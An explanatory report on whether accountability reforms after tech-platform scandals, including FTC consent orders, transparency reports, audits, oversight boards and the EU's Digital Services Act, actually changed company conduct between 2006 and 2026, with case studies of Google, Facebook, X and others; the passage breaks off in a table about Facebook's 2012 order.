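# Did Accountability Reforms After Tech-Platform Scandals Change Company Conduct?

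## What the reforms were and how to tell whether one worked

Accountability reforms are arrangements that make a company answer to someone outside it for how it treats people. Between 2006 and 2026, the large technology platforms, including Google, Airbnb, Twitter (now X) and Facebook (whose parent company became Meta in 2021), had repeated scandals over privacy, discrimination, surveillance and harmful content. Many of these led to reforms. Regulators imposed some, and companies volunteered others, sometimes hoping to avoid legislation. The four recurring instruments were the consent order, the transparency report, the independent audit and the oversight board. They differ considerably in who can enforce them and what a company risks by ignoring them.

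### The four instruments

A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts binding duties, often for 20 years, usually without admitting wrongdoing. When a court enters the settlement, it is called a consent decree. In US privacy cases the other party is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The company signs an agreement and gives up its right to judicial review, and the public then has thirty days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final (FTC, 2025). Typical duties are to run a privacy or security programme and to hire an outside firm, the assessor, to check it about every two years. The order matters mostly because it exposes the company to penalties for later violations. *Privacy Law's False Promise*, by the law professor Ari Waldman (2020), points out that the FTC has very little power to fine a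 company directly, but once an order is final, a federal court can set a civil penalty for each violation. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, as Mondaq's legal commentary *Show Me the Money* explains. The total therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. One continuing failure lasting a year would cost at most about $19 million, a trivial sum for a large platform, whereas counting each of a million misled users separately would raise the maximum to $53 billion.

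A transparency report is a periodic publication by a company of figures on government demands, content removals or other enforcement. For most of the period, companies published these reports voluntarily, chose what to count and could stop at any time. In the United States, the main legal risk was publishing something false, since the FTC can act against claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, now requires online services to publish data on their content moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms and search engines to do so twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover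 for breaching the Act. Earlier reports varied widely in format and in their categories of content, according to the Commission, and the first set on a common template appeared only in February 2026.

An independent audit is an examination of a company's conduct or systems by an outside party. Some companies commission one voluntarily, choosing the auditor and agreeing the scope, and they face little more than embarrassment if they ignore the findings. The DSA requires the largest platforms to have a yearly audit, backed by the same fines, but the company still hires its own auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the audit rules, defines an auditing organisation as one that the audited provider has contracted. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion on some point says so in a disclaimer of opinion. The assessments under FTC orders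 often fall short of an audit. According to Waldman, an auditor examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion independently of the company, while an assessor may rely on management's assertions and measure the company against goals that management framed.

An oversight board is a standing panel of outsiders who review a company's decisions. The best known is the Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust. Its members rule on individual content decisions, and Meta has promised to follow those rulings unless doing so would break the law. They also make policy recommendations, which Meta is free to decline. No regulator enforces the rulings or the recommendations. A company would risk bad press and resignations if it defied its board, and it can dissolve a council that is purely advisory.

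### Scandals and reforms, 2006 to 2026

The dates in the left-hand column are those of the scandal or of its becoming public.

| Scandal | Reform that followed |
|---|---|
| 2006: US internet companies' part in Chinese censorship and surveillance | Global Network Initiative, a voluntary code with outside assessments (2008); Google's first transparency report (2010) |
| 2009–2010: break-ins at Twitter, Facebook's changes to its privacy settings, and Google Buzz, a social network that exposed Gmail users' contacts | FTC consent orders for all three companies (2011; Facebook's became final in 2012) |
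| 2013: Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance | Transparency reports from many more companies (from 2013) |
| Mid-2010s: harassment on Twitter | Trust and Safety Council of outside advisers (2016) |
| 2016: racial discrimination by Airbnb hosts | Review commissioned by Airbnb (2016) |
| 2016: Facebook tools that let advertisers exclude people by race from housing advertisements | Settlements with civil rights groups (2019) and the US Justice Department (2022) |
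| 2016–2018: complaints from civil rights groups about hate speech and voter suppression on Facebook | Civil rights audit commissioned by Facebook (2018–2020) |
| 2018: Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook users' data | Second FTC order for Facebook, with a $5 billion penalty (2019) |
| 2018: disputes over what Facebook removed and what it left up | Reports on content removal (2018); Oversight Board (first cases 2020) |
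| 2018: Google's work on Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage | Google's AI Principles (2018) |
| 2019: Twitter's use of security phone numbers for advertising | Second FTC order for Twitter, with a $150 million penalty (2022) |
| Years of dispute over illegal content and disinformation | DSA (2022); first audit reports (2024); harmonised transparency reports (2026) |
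| 2025: a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT | Parental controls from OpenAI (2025) |

Reforms often overlapped. Between 2018 and 2022 Facebook faced a new privacy order, a civil rights audit, a settlement over advertising and a new Oversight Board, so it is hard to credit any one of them with a given change.

### Form without practice

Companies tend to describe a reform by its outputs, the things it produces, such as a report, a ruling or a new policy. An outcome is what changes for the people affected. A reform can produce all its outputs without changing the outcome. A privacy policy, for example, is an output, and its intended outcome is that users know what happens to their data. Waldman cites an estimate that a user would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visit, and a survey in which more than half of Americans wrongly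 believed that a company with a privacy policy doesn't share customers' information with anyone.

A reform acts as a constraint when it leads a company to make a costly change in conduct that it probably would not have made or kept otherwise. Compliance is symbolic when a company adopts the visible form of a reform but continues the practice the reform was meant to change.

Sociologists had the idea long before platforms existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that much of an organisation's formal structure, such as its departments, job titles and procedures, reflects what society expects a proper organisation to have. Having it brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps the work. The standard theory was that organisations set up this structure to coordinate work, but researchers kept finding rules that people broke and decisions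 that nobody carried out. Meyer and Rowan explained that because formal structure often gets in the way of the work, organisations let the two diverge, which they called decoupling. Goals become vague (hospitals "treat, not cure, patients"), data on results become hard to see, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Accrediting bodies and government agencies go along with this because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

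Decoupling doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in decoupled organisations mostly believe in the formal structure and work hard behind the scenes to get good results. They also thought that promising reform only partly helps an organisation manage a gap between structure and practice, because it has to admit that its present arrangements are inadequate. Their paper illustrates this theory but doesn't test it. They expected structure and practice to stay closer together where outsiders can easily judge the product. Users can tell whether a search engine finds things, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company deleted a file of location data, so we would expect decoupling in privacy.

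In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power applied the same suspicion to checking itself. Auditing had expanded explosively in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, with medical, environmental, teaching and technology audits joining the financial kind. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors can seldom watch the work, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce the records they need. Critics asked how these effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers with a later model in which the audit trail itself helps shape what the organisation does.

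Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) examines how US employers responded to the ban on workplace discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The ban didn't spell out what employers had to do, so they introduced written policies, training, diversity offices and internal complaint procedures, many of which were ineffective. Judges then came to accept the existence of these measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the companies a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

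Waldman found the same sequence in privacy, using interviews with engineers, lawyers and compliance staff along with product demonstrations and trade literature. It begins with a vague duty, such as the FTC's demand for "adequate" notice to consumers. In-house professionals have to interpret the duty, and many treat it as a risk of fines and lawsuits for the company, although the law was meant to prevent harm to users. Companies then adopt checklists and templates, and regulators accept the resulting paperwork. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with an executive who told Waldman that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".

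Evidence from thirteen people can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Waldman also grants that many privacy staff fight hard for users, and that the same offices and checklists do some good where companies take them seriously. TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* discusses *Industry Unbound*, the book that grew out of this work. The interviewer accepted that Waldman's critique raises points the field must address, but still thought many privacy laws and company programmes were generally a good thing. Both positions are compatible with the evidence so far. The existence of a privacy office or an audit report seems to show very little about what a company does, because Meyer and Rowan would expect to find the same structures at companies whose practices differ widely.

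### Four questions

Judging whether a reform constrained a company or was only symbolic requires answering four questions. Did the company's conduct change? Would it have changed without the reform? Did the company give up anything by changing? Did the change last after attention faded?

Conduct means what the company does with people's data, money or posts, such as what it collects, who sees which advertisement and what it takes down. The best evidence comes from people with no stake in the answer, such as researchers who run their own tests on a platform, or from documents that the company did not write for publication. A company's own account of its progress is worth reading, but the company has obvious reasons to present it favorably. A change in conduct can still leave users no better off, so the effect on users needs a separate check.

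The hardest part of judging a reform is establishing whether the change would have happened anyway, and before-and-after figures are a poor guide to that. In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 discrimination complaints in the year before a reform and 7,000 in the year after, and the company credits the reform for the 30% drop. Over the same two years, complaints at a comparable company with no reform fall 25%, from 8,000 to 6,000. If the first company's complaints had fallen at that rate, it would have ended with 7,500, so the reform accounts for roughly 500 of the 3,000 fewer complaints.

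Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison, and its accuracy depends on the choice of comparison company. If the second company cleaned up because it feared the same regulator, the 500 understates the reform's effect. If complaints routinely swing by 5% from year to year, the reform may have had no effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of harm, because making the complaint form easier or harder to find can move the count in the opposite direction from discrimination. No company closely matches a platform the size of Facebook, so researchers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the timing of a change, internal documents about why managers made it, or what the same company did in countries where the reform did not apply.

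A reform is more likely to have forced a change if managers had to give up revenue, withdraw a profitable feature or delay a launch to make it. If the change cost the company nothing, the company might well have made it without the reform, even if it greatly benefits users. Compliance spending and fines are weak evidence, since a large privacy department can be expensive and still symbolic, and a company can pay a fine and then carry on as before.

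Pressure on a company is usually strongest in the weeks after a scandal, when journalists and legislators are watching, so better evidence of whether a reform worked comes years later, after a change of owner, strategy or government. A consent order typically binds a company for two decades, though that helps only if the regulator keeps checking, while a company can drop a voluntary report as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A reform can also constrain a company for three years and then stop doing so, so the judgment of whether it worked can depend on the year in which it is assessed.

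## Transparency reports, from government demands to content removal (2006 to 2026)

Transparency reporting by internet companies grew out of what some of them did in China. In April 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website his notes on a Communist Party instruction about press coverage of the Tiananmen Square anniversary. Yahoo gave Chinese investigators account information that helped identify him, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In February 2006 members of the US House of Representatives questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco about their business in China. Some members proposed a law to restrict what such companies could hand over to repressive governments, but it never passed.

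### The Global Network Initiative

Yahoo, Google and Microsoft instead negotiated a voluntary code with human rights groups, academics and investors, and launched it in October 2008 as the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Members promise to read government demands narrowly, to ask for the legal basis in writing and to study the risks to users before entering a country. They also agree to let outside assessors check whether they do so.

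Yahoo did change some of its conduct. Before it expanded its Vietnamese-language services, it assessed the risks and decided to run them from Singapore, where Vietnamese police would find it harder to demand users' data. This addressed the danger that Shi Tao had faced. But the account comes from Yahoo itself, and the GNI was only part of the reason for the change, because Yahoo had also been through a second, harsher hearing in Congress and had settled a lawsuit by the families of imprisoned users in 2007.

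The assessments are weaker evidence. Each company picks its assessor from a GNI-approved list, and the GNI's board, which includes representatives of member companies, decides whether the company passes. In the rounds published in 2014, 2016 and 2020, the board found in favour of every company assessed. The assessors in the first round couldn't examine how companies handled US national security demands, because the law kept those demands secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and founding member, had already resigned in October 2013 because companies were unable to share some information with their partners in the GNI.

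In April 2010 Google went further than the code required and published a map showing how many demands each government had sent it in the second half of 2009. Brazil sent the most demands for user data, with 3,663, followed by the United States with 3,580. For China, where the original scandal had happened, the map showed a question mark instead of a number, because Chinese officials treat censorship demands as state secrets.

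### Reporting after Snowden

Few companies followed Google at first. Twitter published its first report in 2012 and Microsoft in March 2013. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). One set described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from nine internet companies. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers. They now had a strong commercial reason to publish figures, because customers abroad might stay if they could see that the demands covered only a tiny share of accounts. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple published their first reports before the end of 2013, and the telephone companies Verizon and AT&T followed early in 2014.

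The law stopped companies from publishing the figures that mattered most, their counts of national security demands. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the letters that the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval, usually carry a duty of secrecy. Google, Microsoft and others asked the secret court that issues the surveillance orders for permission to publish totals. In January 2014 the Justice Department reached a settlement that let them report each type of demand in bands of 1,000, or all national security demands together in bands of 250. Congress wrote a similar scheme into law in 2015, with some narrower bands.

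Even these ranges were informative. Yahoo, for example, could disclose that orders for the content of communications had covered between 30,000 and 30,999 accounts in the first half of 2013. But a company with no orders and a company with 900 would both report 0 to 999. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers. It lost in the federal appeals court in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

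Government demands for Google users' data kept rising, from 25,879 worldwide in the first half of 2013 to 44,943 in the first half of 2016, an increase of 74%. Google produced at least some data for 65% of demands in the first period and 64% in the second. The number of users was also growing, so these totals can't show whether governments would have made even more demands without the reports. But there is no sign in them that publicity led governments to ask for less or Google to refuse more often.

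Google's responses to US authorities had changed earlier. Between the first half of 2011 and the first half of 2013, the share of US demands for which it produced data fell from 93% to 83%, while the number of demands rose from 5,950 to 10,918. Snowden's documents appeared only in the last month of that period, so they can't have caused the fall. A more likely cause is *United States v. Warshak*, in which a federal appeals court held in December 2010 that the government needs a warrant to read someone's email. The ruling was binding in only four states, but Google and other large providers began to insist on warrants for content nationwide.

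Lawsuits also account for some of the later changes. In 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over orders that forbade it to tell customers about demands for their data. In its complaint, Microsoft counted 2,576 such orders in 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. The department changed its policy in 2017 so that most secrecy orders would last a year or less, and Microsoft dropped the case. The count helped by showing a judge how routine indefinite secrecy had become, but Microsoft also had to pay for a lawsuit against the government.

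Encryption probably did more for users than either. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA was tapping the private links between data centres at Google and Yahoo, and both companies moved quickly to encrypt those links. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that the company could no longer unlock a customer's phone for the police, and in 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption to its users' messages. The companies were responding to the leaks and to worried customers. Transparency reports could not have prompted Google and Yahoo to encrypt their links, because the reports count government demands and an agency can tap a cable without sending the company one.

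### Reports on what companies remove

From 2018 companies also used transparency reports to show how they enforced their own rules. That year YouTube and Facebook published their first detailed figures on the posts and videos they had removed for breaking those rules. A group of academics and civil society organisations, including EFF, drew up the Santa Clara Principles, under which a company should publish the number of posts and accounts it acts against, tell each affected user why, and offer an appeal. Twelve large companies had endorsed the principles by 2019. In EFF's scorecard of sixteen platforms that year, only Reddit met all six criteria, one of which was endorsing the principles.

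Germany made reporting compulsory with its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018. Large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and publish figures on complaints every six months, with fines of up to €50 million for violations. For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported complaints about 264,818 items and YouTube about 214,827. Facebook reported 1,704, though it had far more German users than Twitter.

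The gap came mostly from the design of the complaint form. Facebook kept its NetzDG form separate from the ordinary button for reporting a post, and users had to click through several pages to find it. Complaints made with the ordinary button didn't count. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, saying it had reported only a fraction of the complaints it received and so given the public a distorted picture. The fine was 4% of the maximum and tiny for a company of Facebook's size, but it established that a regulator could punish a misleading report. Under the voluntary system, no one had been able to do that unless the company had deceived consumers.

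In August 2021 Facebook published a new report on the posts, links and pages that Americans saw most often from April to June. It did so partly to answer journalists who had used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool, to show that right-wing commentators often drew the most reactions and comments. The most-viewed content in Facebook's report was much blander, and included recipes and pets. Two days later the *New York Times* revealed that the company had prepared a report for January to March and shelved it. The most-viewed link in that report was a news article about a Florida doctor who had died after a Covid-19 vaccination, which executives feared would look bad. Facebook released the report the next day, saying that it had held it back to fix problems. Because the reports were voluntary, Facebook could choose which quarter to start with, and readers learned of the earlier report only through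 a leak.

### How the denominator changes the result

A company that publishes a percentage chooses what to divide by, and the choice can turn a poor result into an impressive one. In an invented example, users of a platform write 10 million posts in a month, of which 20,000 break its rule against hate speech. Software finds and removes 950 of these before anyone complains. Complaints from users lead moderators to remove another 50, and the software never removes a post by mistake. The platform could truthfully publish any of these figures:

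| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Posts removed before a complaint, out of all posts removed (950 ÷ 1,000) | 95% |
| Posts the software handled correctly, out of all posts (9,980,950 ÷ 10,000,000) | 99.8% |
| Hateful posts still up, out of all posts (19,000 ÷ 10,000,000) | 0.19% |
| Hateful posts removed, out of all hateful posts (1,000 ÷ 20,000) | 5% |

The platform has left up 95% of the hate speech, even though the first three figures look excellent. The second figure is so high mainly because almost all posts are harmless, and software that removed nothing would also score 99.8%.

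Facebook reported in 2021 that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found about 97% before any user complained. Internal documents released that year by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included an estimate that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Facebook replied that the better measure was how often users saw hate speech, which it put at about five views in every 10,000 and falling. This is reasonable, because a hateful post that nobody sees does little harm. But it also means that the 97% figure Facebook had been advertising showed very little about users' experience.

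The EU reports published in 2026 include a real example of the second calculation. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content had an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall (the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches) of 0.15%. Taken literally, this means the software misses more than 99% of rule-breaking items, though YouTube may have calculated recall in some unusual way. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. If the EU had not required both numbers, a company could have published only its accuracy.

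### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The DSA replaced voluntary reporting with a legal duty, and X's conduct is fairly strong evidence that the law constrained it. X, then called Twitter, had voluntarily published global transparency reports since 2012, but after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, it published no full one until September 2024. During that gap, it still published the separate report that the DSA required. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) describes that report as arguably the most comprehensive of those from the eight large social media platforms studied.

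Trujillo and colleagues mainly studied a second duty. Each time a platform removes or restricts a post or suspends an account in the EU, it must file a statement of reasons in a public database run by the Commission. The statement records the type of content, the rule it broke, the dates and whether software made the decision. The researchers analysed all 353 million statements that the eight platforms filed in the first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024, and compared them with the platforms' own reports.

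Platforms' transparency reports often disagreed with the statements they filed in the database. TikTok reported that software alone had removed 45% of the non-advertising content it took down, but the share was 95% in its database statements. Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated removal in their reports but filed no statements marking a decision as fully automated. Meta may have understood the term differently, since its staff check samples of what the software does. Some errors looked innocent. For example, Snapchat attributed a few hundred statements to "trusted flaggers", an official EU status that nobody yet held, apparently because it had an internal programme of the same name.

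X's statements were much harder to believe. It filed 466,000 in 100 days, but its own report listed 2.05 million actions in 54 days, about eight times as many per day. According to the statements, X used no automation and acted on every item the day it was posted. X classified 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, the category for AI-generated images and video. According to its own report, software carried out 74% of the actions against accounts, mostly for spam and manipulation. The periods only partly overlap, but no plausible change in moderation over a few weeks could explain the differences.

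The database's design was part of the problem. Its content-type field had no option for accounts, so platforms that acted against whole accounts often entered "other". The form also made useful details optional, and the platforms mostly omitted them. None of the eight platforms gave the language of any post, though they know it well enough to sell advertising by language.

Problems in the first 100 days could simply reflect the newness of the system, so a 2025 study by some of the same researchers tested this with later records. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, comparing the last 100 days of that period with the first 100 days of the database. On average, platforms gave the vaguest available reason, that the content fell outside the "scope of platform service", in 43% of statements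 at first and 41% a year later. X still reported no delays and almost no automation, with no statistically significant change. TikTok had filed about 12,000 statements in which it removed content before the user had published it.

Tessa and colleagues also looked for signs that platforms had moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024, as several said they had in official risk assessments released after the vote. They compared the number of decisions and the delays before, during and after the vote and found no meaningful shift. The one clear exception came in September, when LinkedIn acted against many comments containing election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. Platforms may still have taken special measures that produce no removals, such as hiring specialist staff, or the database's categories may have been too coarse to show a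 change. But if the database can't distinguish a platform that prepared for an election from one that didn't, it is a poor tool for checking such claims.

The Commission's common templates applied to the companies' own reports. In a 2026 study, Trujillo and colleagues compared the first reports on the new templates, which cover July to December 2025, with the 630 million statements the same eight platforms filed for those months. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, with one column for the reports and one for the statements, and the two columns should match.

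| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
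| X | none | 20.9 million |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest come within about 10%, so accurate reporting at this scale is possible. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days. It then filed with a median delay of about a month, although the law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". Its statements covered only illegal content, nearly all of it labelled synthetic media.

The researchers scored each platform from 1 to 5 for the quality of its reporting. X got 1.00 for its database entries and 4.67 for its report, which tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest score. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X handle the two duties. The scores depend on the researchers' judgment and choice of weights, and a high score means that a report is complete and consistent, not that it is true. Still, a reader who saw only X's report would think the company complied very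 well. Its database entries look like symbolic compliance, because they meet the formal requirements but nobody could use them to check X's moderation.

The templates made this kind of checking much easier, because a program can now compare files that researchers previously had to read by hand. They also exposed mistakes that a regulator could easily catch, such as YouTube's report of 47 million monthly signed-in users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

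### What outsiders did with raw data

Platforms have changed more visibly when outsiders could examine posts, listings or advertisements directly. *The Case for Transparency* (Shiffman and Silverman, 2025) collects cases in which such research led a company or government to act.

In 2018 the researcher Ray Serrato examined about 15,000 posts by supporters of a hardline nationalist group in Myanmar, using a data feed that Facebook offered at the time. He found that interactions with the posts had risen by 200% as violence against the Rohingya minority escalated. His findings and the reporting that followed added to the pressure on Facebook, which admitted later that year that it had done too little. The company put more money and staff into Myanmar, but too late to help the Rohingya who had already been targeted.

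Several cases involve covert political campaigns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies disinformation, used Twitter's data to find fake accounts promoting the hashtag #IStandWithPutin, and Twitter banned more than 100 accounts. In 2024 reporters at Australia's ABC News found five Facebook pages, run from Nigeria, that were spreading Russian talking points before the British general election. Meta removed them within days of the story. A platform loses almost nothing by removing a few fake accounts, so these cases are good evidence that the data made a difference but weak evidence that it constrained the platforms.

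The change was more costly in short-term rentals. Airbnb had argued that most of its hosts let a room or a single home and so had little effect on housing. From 2015 the activist project Inside Airbnb copied listings from the company's website and showed that some hosts controlled many units, and in some cities they controlled hundreds. Cities used the data to write and enforce limits on rentals. New York now requires hosts to be present during a short stay and allows at most two guests. Airbnb hadn't volunteered the data, and it lost business because of the limits.

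Shiffman and Silverman acknowledge that it is difficult to tie a company's decision to one piece of research. The dates undermine one of their examples. They credit a *New York Times* article about radicalisation on YouTube with a change to YouTube's recommendations, which they say was announced a week before the article appeared, but the announcement they cite is from January 2019 and the article is from June. They also gathered their cases by asking researchers, journalists and former platform employees for examples, which would leave out the studies that companies ignored. Silverman co-founded CrowdTangle, so he has an interest in showing that such tools matter. The cases therefore can't establish how often raw data leads to change, but the better ones show a specific action following a specific finding that the company had not chosen to publish, which is missing from the record of company-written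 reports. ProPublica's 2016 test of Facebook's housing advertisements, another of their cases, fits this pattern.

Most of the tools behind these cases have since closed. In 2019, Facebook shut the feed that Serrato had used. Twitter ended free access to its data in early 2023, even for research, and many projects stopped, as Trujillo and colleagues describe. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms, which had produced much of the embarrassing coverage. Companies had offered these tools voluntarily, and no US law prevented them from withdrawing access once it became awkward or expensive.

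The DSA was meant to fill the gap in Europe. It requires the largest platforms to let eligible researchers study public data, and further rules, adopted in July 2025, cover internal data. Researchers need a national regulator's approval to get the internal data, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*.

### The fine on X

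The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*) and on 5 December 2025 fined it €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the breaches. X sold its blue checkmark, once a sign that Twitter had verified an account, in a way that deceived users and exposed them to impersonation and scams. Its public archive of advertisements was too incomplete and unreliable for researchers to use. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data, for instance through terms of service that forbade them to collect posts automatically. The decision did not penalise X for its implausible entries in the moderation database.

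X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, but it also paid the fine. It could have provided a financial guarantee instead while the case continued, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). The case has since become a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a right to make laws to protect its citizens and would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The court had not ruled by then.

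X's response to the three breaches matters more than the payment. In March 2026 it proposed changes to the checkmark for European users, and the Commission accepted them in July, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas da por buenos los cambios de Musk en la marca azul* (2026). The changes may not have helped users much. Two weeks later, in *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) still described the badge as a source of confusion that scammers could exploit. They considered the way X's algorithm treats accounts with the badge a greater danger.

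X has so far only made promises on the other two breaches. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will add better search and more information to its advertising archive. It will also process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it themselves. X had shown no sign of offering this before the fine, so the law probably forced the concession. But much of the plan would restore, for approved researchers in one region, access to data that Twitter had offered widely until 2023.

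The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, reviewed the plan in June and judged it insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The European Commission accepted it anyway in July, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside firm's audit of the results.

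## The first privacy orders against Google, Twitter and Facebook (2011 to 2018)

Unlike the European Commission, which could fine X for its first breach of the DSA, the FTC could not fine Google, Twitter and Facebook over their early privacy scandals. Congress had never passed a general privacy law, so the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, an old ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and on consent orders that exposed companies to large fines for a second offence.

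### How an FTC order works

An FTC case starts with an investigation, often after a complaint from an advocacy group. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they vote to issue their own complaint, which is an accusation, not a finding. By then the company has usually negotiated a settlement with the agency's staff, so the public sees the accusation and the proposed order on the same day.

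The company normally pays no fine at this stage. When a member of the public wanted Facebook fined, the FTC replied in its *Letters to Commenters* (2012) that it could seek penalties only if Facebook breached the final order. Those penalties could be up to $16,000 per violation per day. To collect them, the FTC normally has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which sues in federal court and has to prove the breach. Users can't sue under Section 5 themselves.

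Facebook's order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012), runs for 20 years and contains the usual terms. Facebook may not misrepresent how far users can control their information, what third parties can obtain or how it checks the protections those third parties provide. It must get a user's express consent before sharing information in a way that materially exceeds the user's privacy settings. It must also run a written privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, with named staff, a risk assessment, controls for the risks identified and regular tests of those controls.

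Facebook picked and paid the assessor who checked its privacy programme every two years, though an FTC official could reject the choice. The assessor had to list the controls, explain why they suited a company of Facebook's size, and certify that they had worked well enough throughout the period to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Facebook had to send the first report to the FTC, but later ones only on request.

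### Google, Twitter and an early penalty

Google launched Buzz inside Gmail in February 2010. Users could click "Sweet! Check out Buzz" or "Nah, go to my inbox", but according to the FTC, Google enrolled some of those who clicked "Nah" in parts of the network anyway. It also failed to make clear that Buzz would by default publish the names of the people a user emailed most. For some users, these included ex-spouses or patients. Google changed Buzz after thousands of complaints, well before it settled with the FTC in March 2011. The settlement was the FTC's first to require a comprehensive privacy programme.

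Twitter's order, which became final the same month, was mainly about security. Hackers had twice taken administrative control of the service between January and May 2009, which let them read private tweets and send fake ones from any account. The FTC barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading users about how it protected their information. Twitter also had to run a security programme and have it assessed every other year for ten years. The FTC first penalised a breach of this order in 2022.

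The FTC moved much faster against Google. Apple's Safari browser by default blocked most tracking cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Google had told Safari users that this setting would keep them out of its advertising tracking. But according to the FTC, for several months in 2011 and 2012 Google used an exception in the setting to place a temporary cookie, which then let its tracking cookie through. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the practice in February 2012. Google denied liability but agreed that August to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for breaching an FTC order.

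The case shows that the FTC could enforce an order quickly when a company had made a specific false statement. The penalty was a weak deterrent because it equalled roughly four hours of Google's sales, on revenue of about $50 billion that year. Google had stopped the tracking months before the settlement, after the newspaper contacted it. The outside assessment played no visible part in the case. In a 2012 report, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) found that Google had implemented and maintained a comprehensive privacy programme (MLex, *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, 2019).

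### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook faced a longer list of accusations when it settled with the FTC in November 2011. The FTC alleged that in December 2009 Facebook made public information that users might have marked as private, such as their friend lists. It also alleged that when users restricted their information to "Friends Only", Facebook still shared it with the apps their friends used. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had told Congress about this sharing with apps in June 2008, according to its chronology, *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

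Apps could still collect friends' data after the order became final in August 2012. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed his app, and Facebook let it collect data about their friends too. Kogan then broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Facebook eventually put the number of people affected at up to 87 million, or more than 300 for each person who had installed the app.

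The table compares the order's terms with the app-related charges in the Justice Department's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019). Facebook settled for $5 billion that year without admitting or denying the charges.

| Duty in the 2012 order | What the government alleged |
|---|---|
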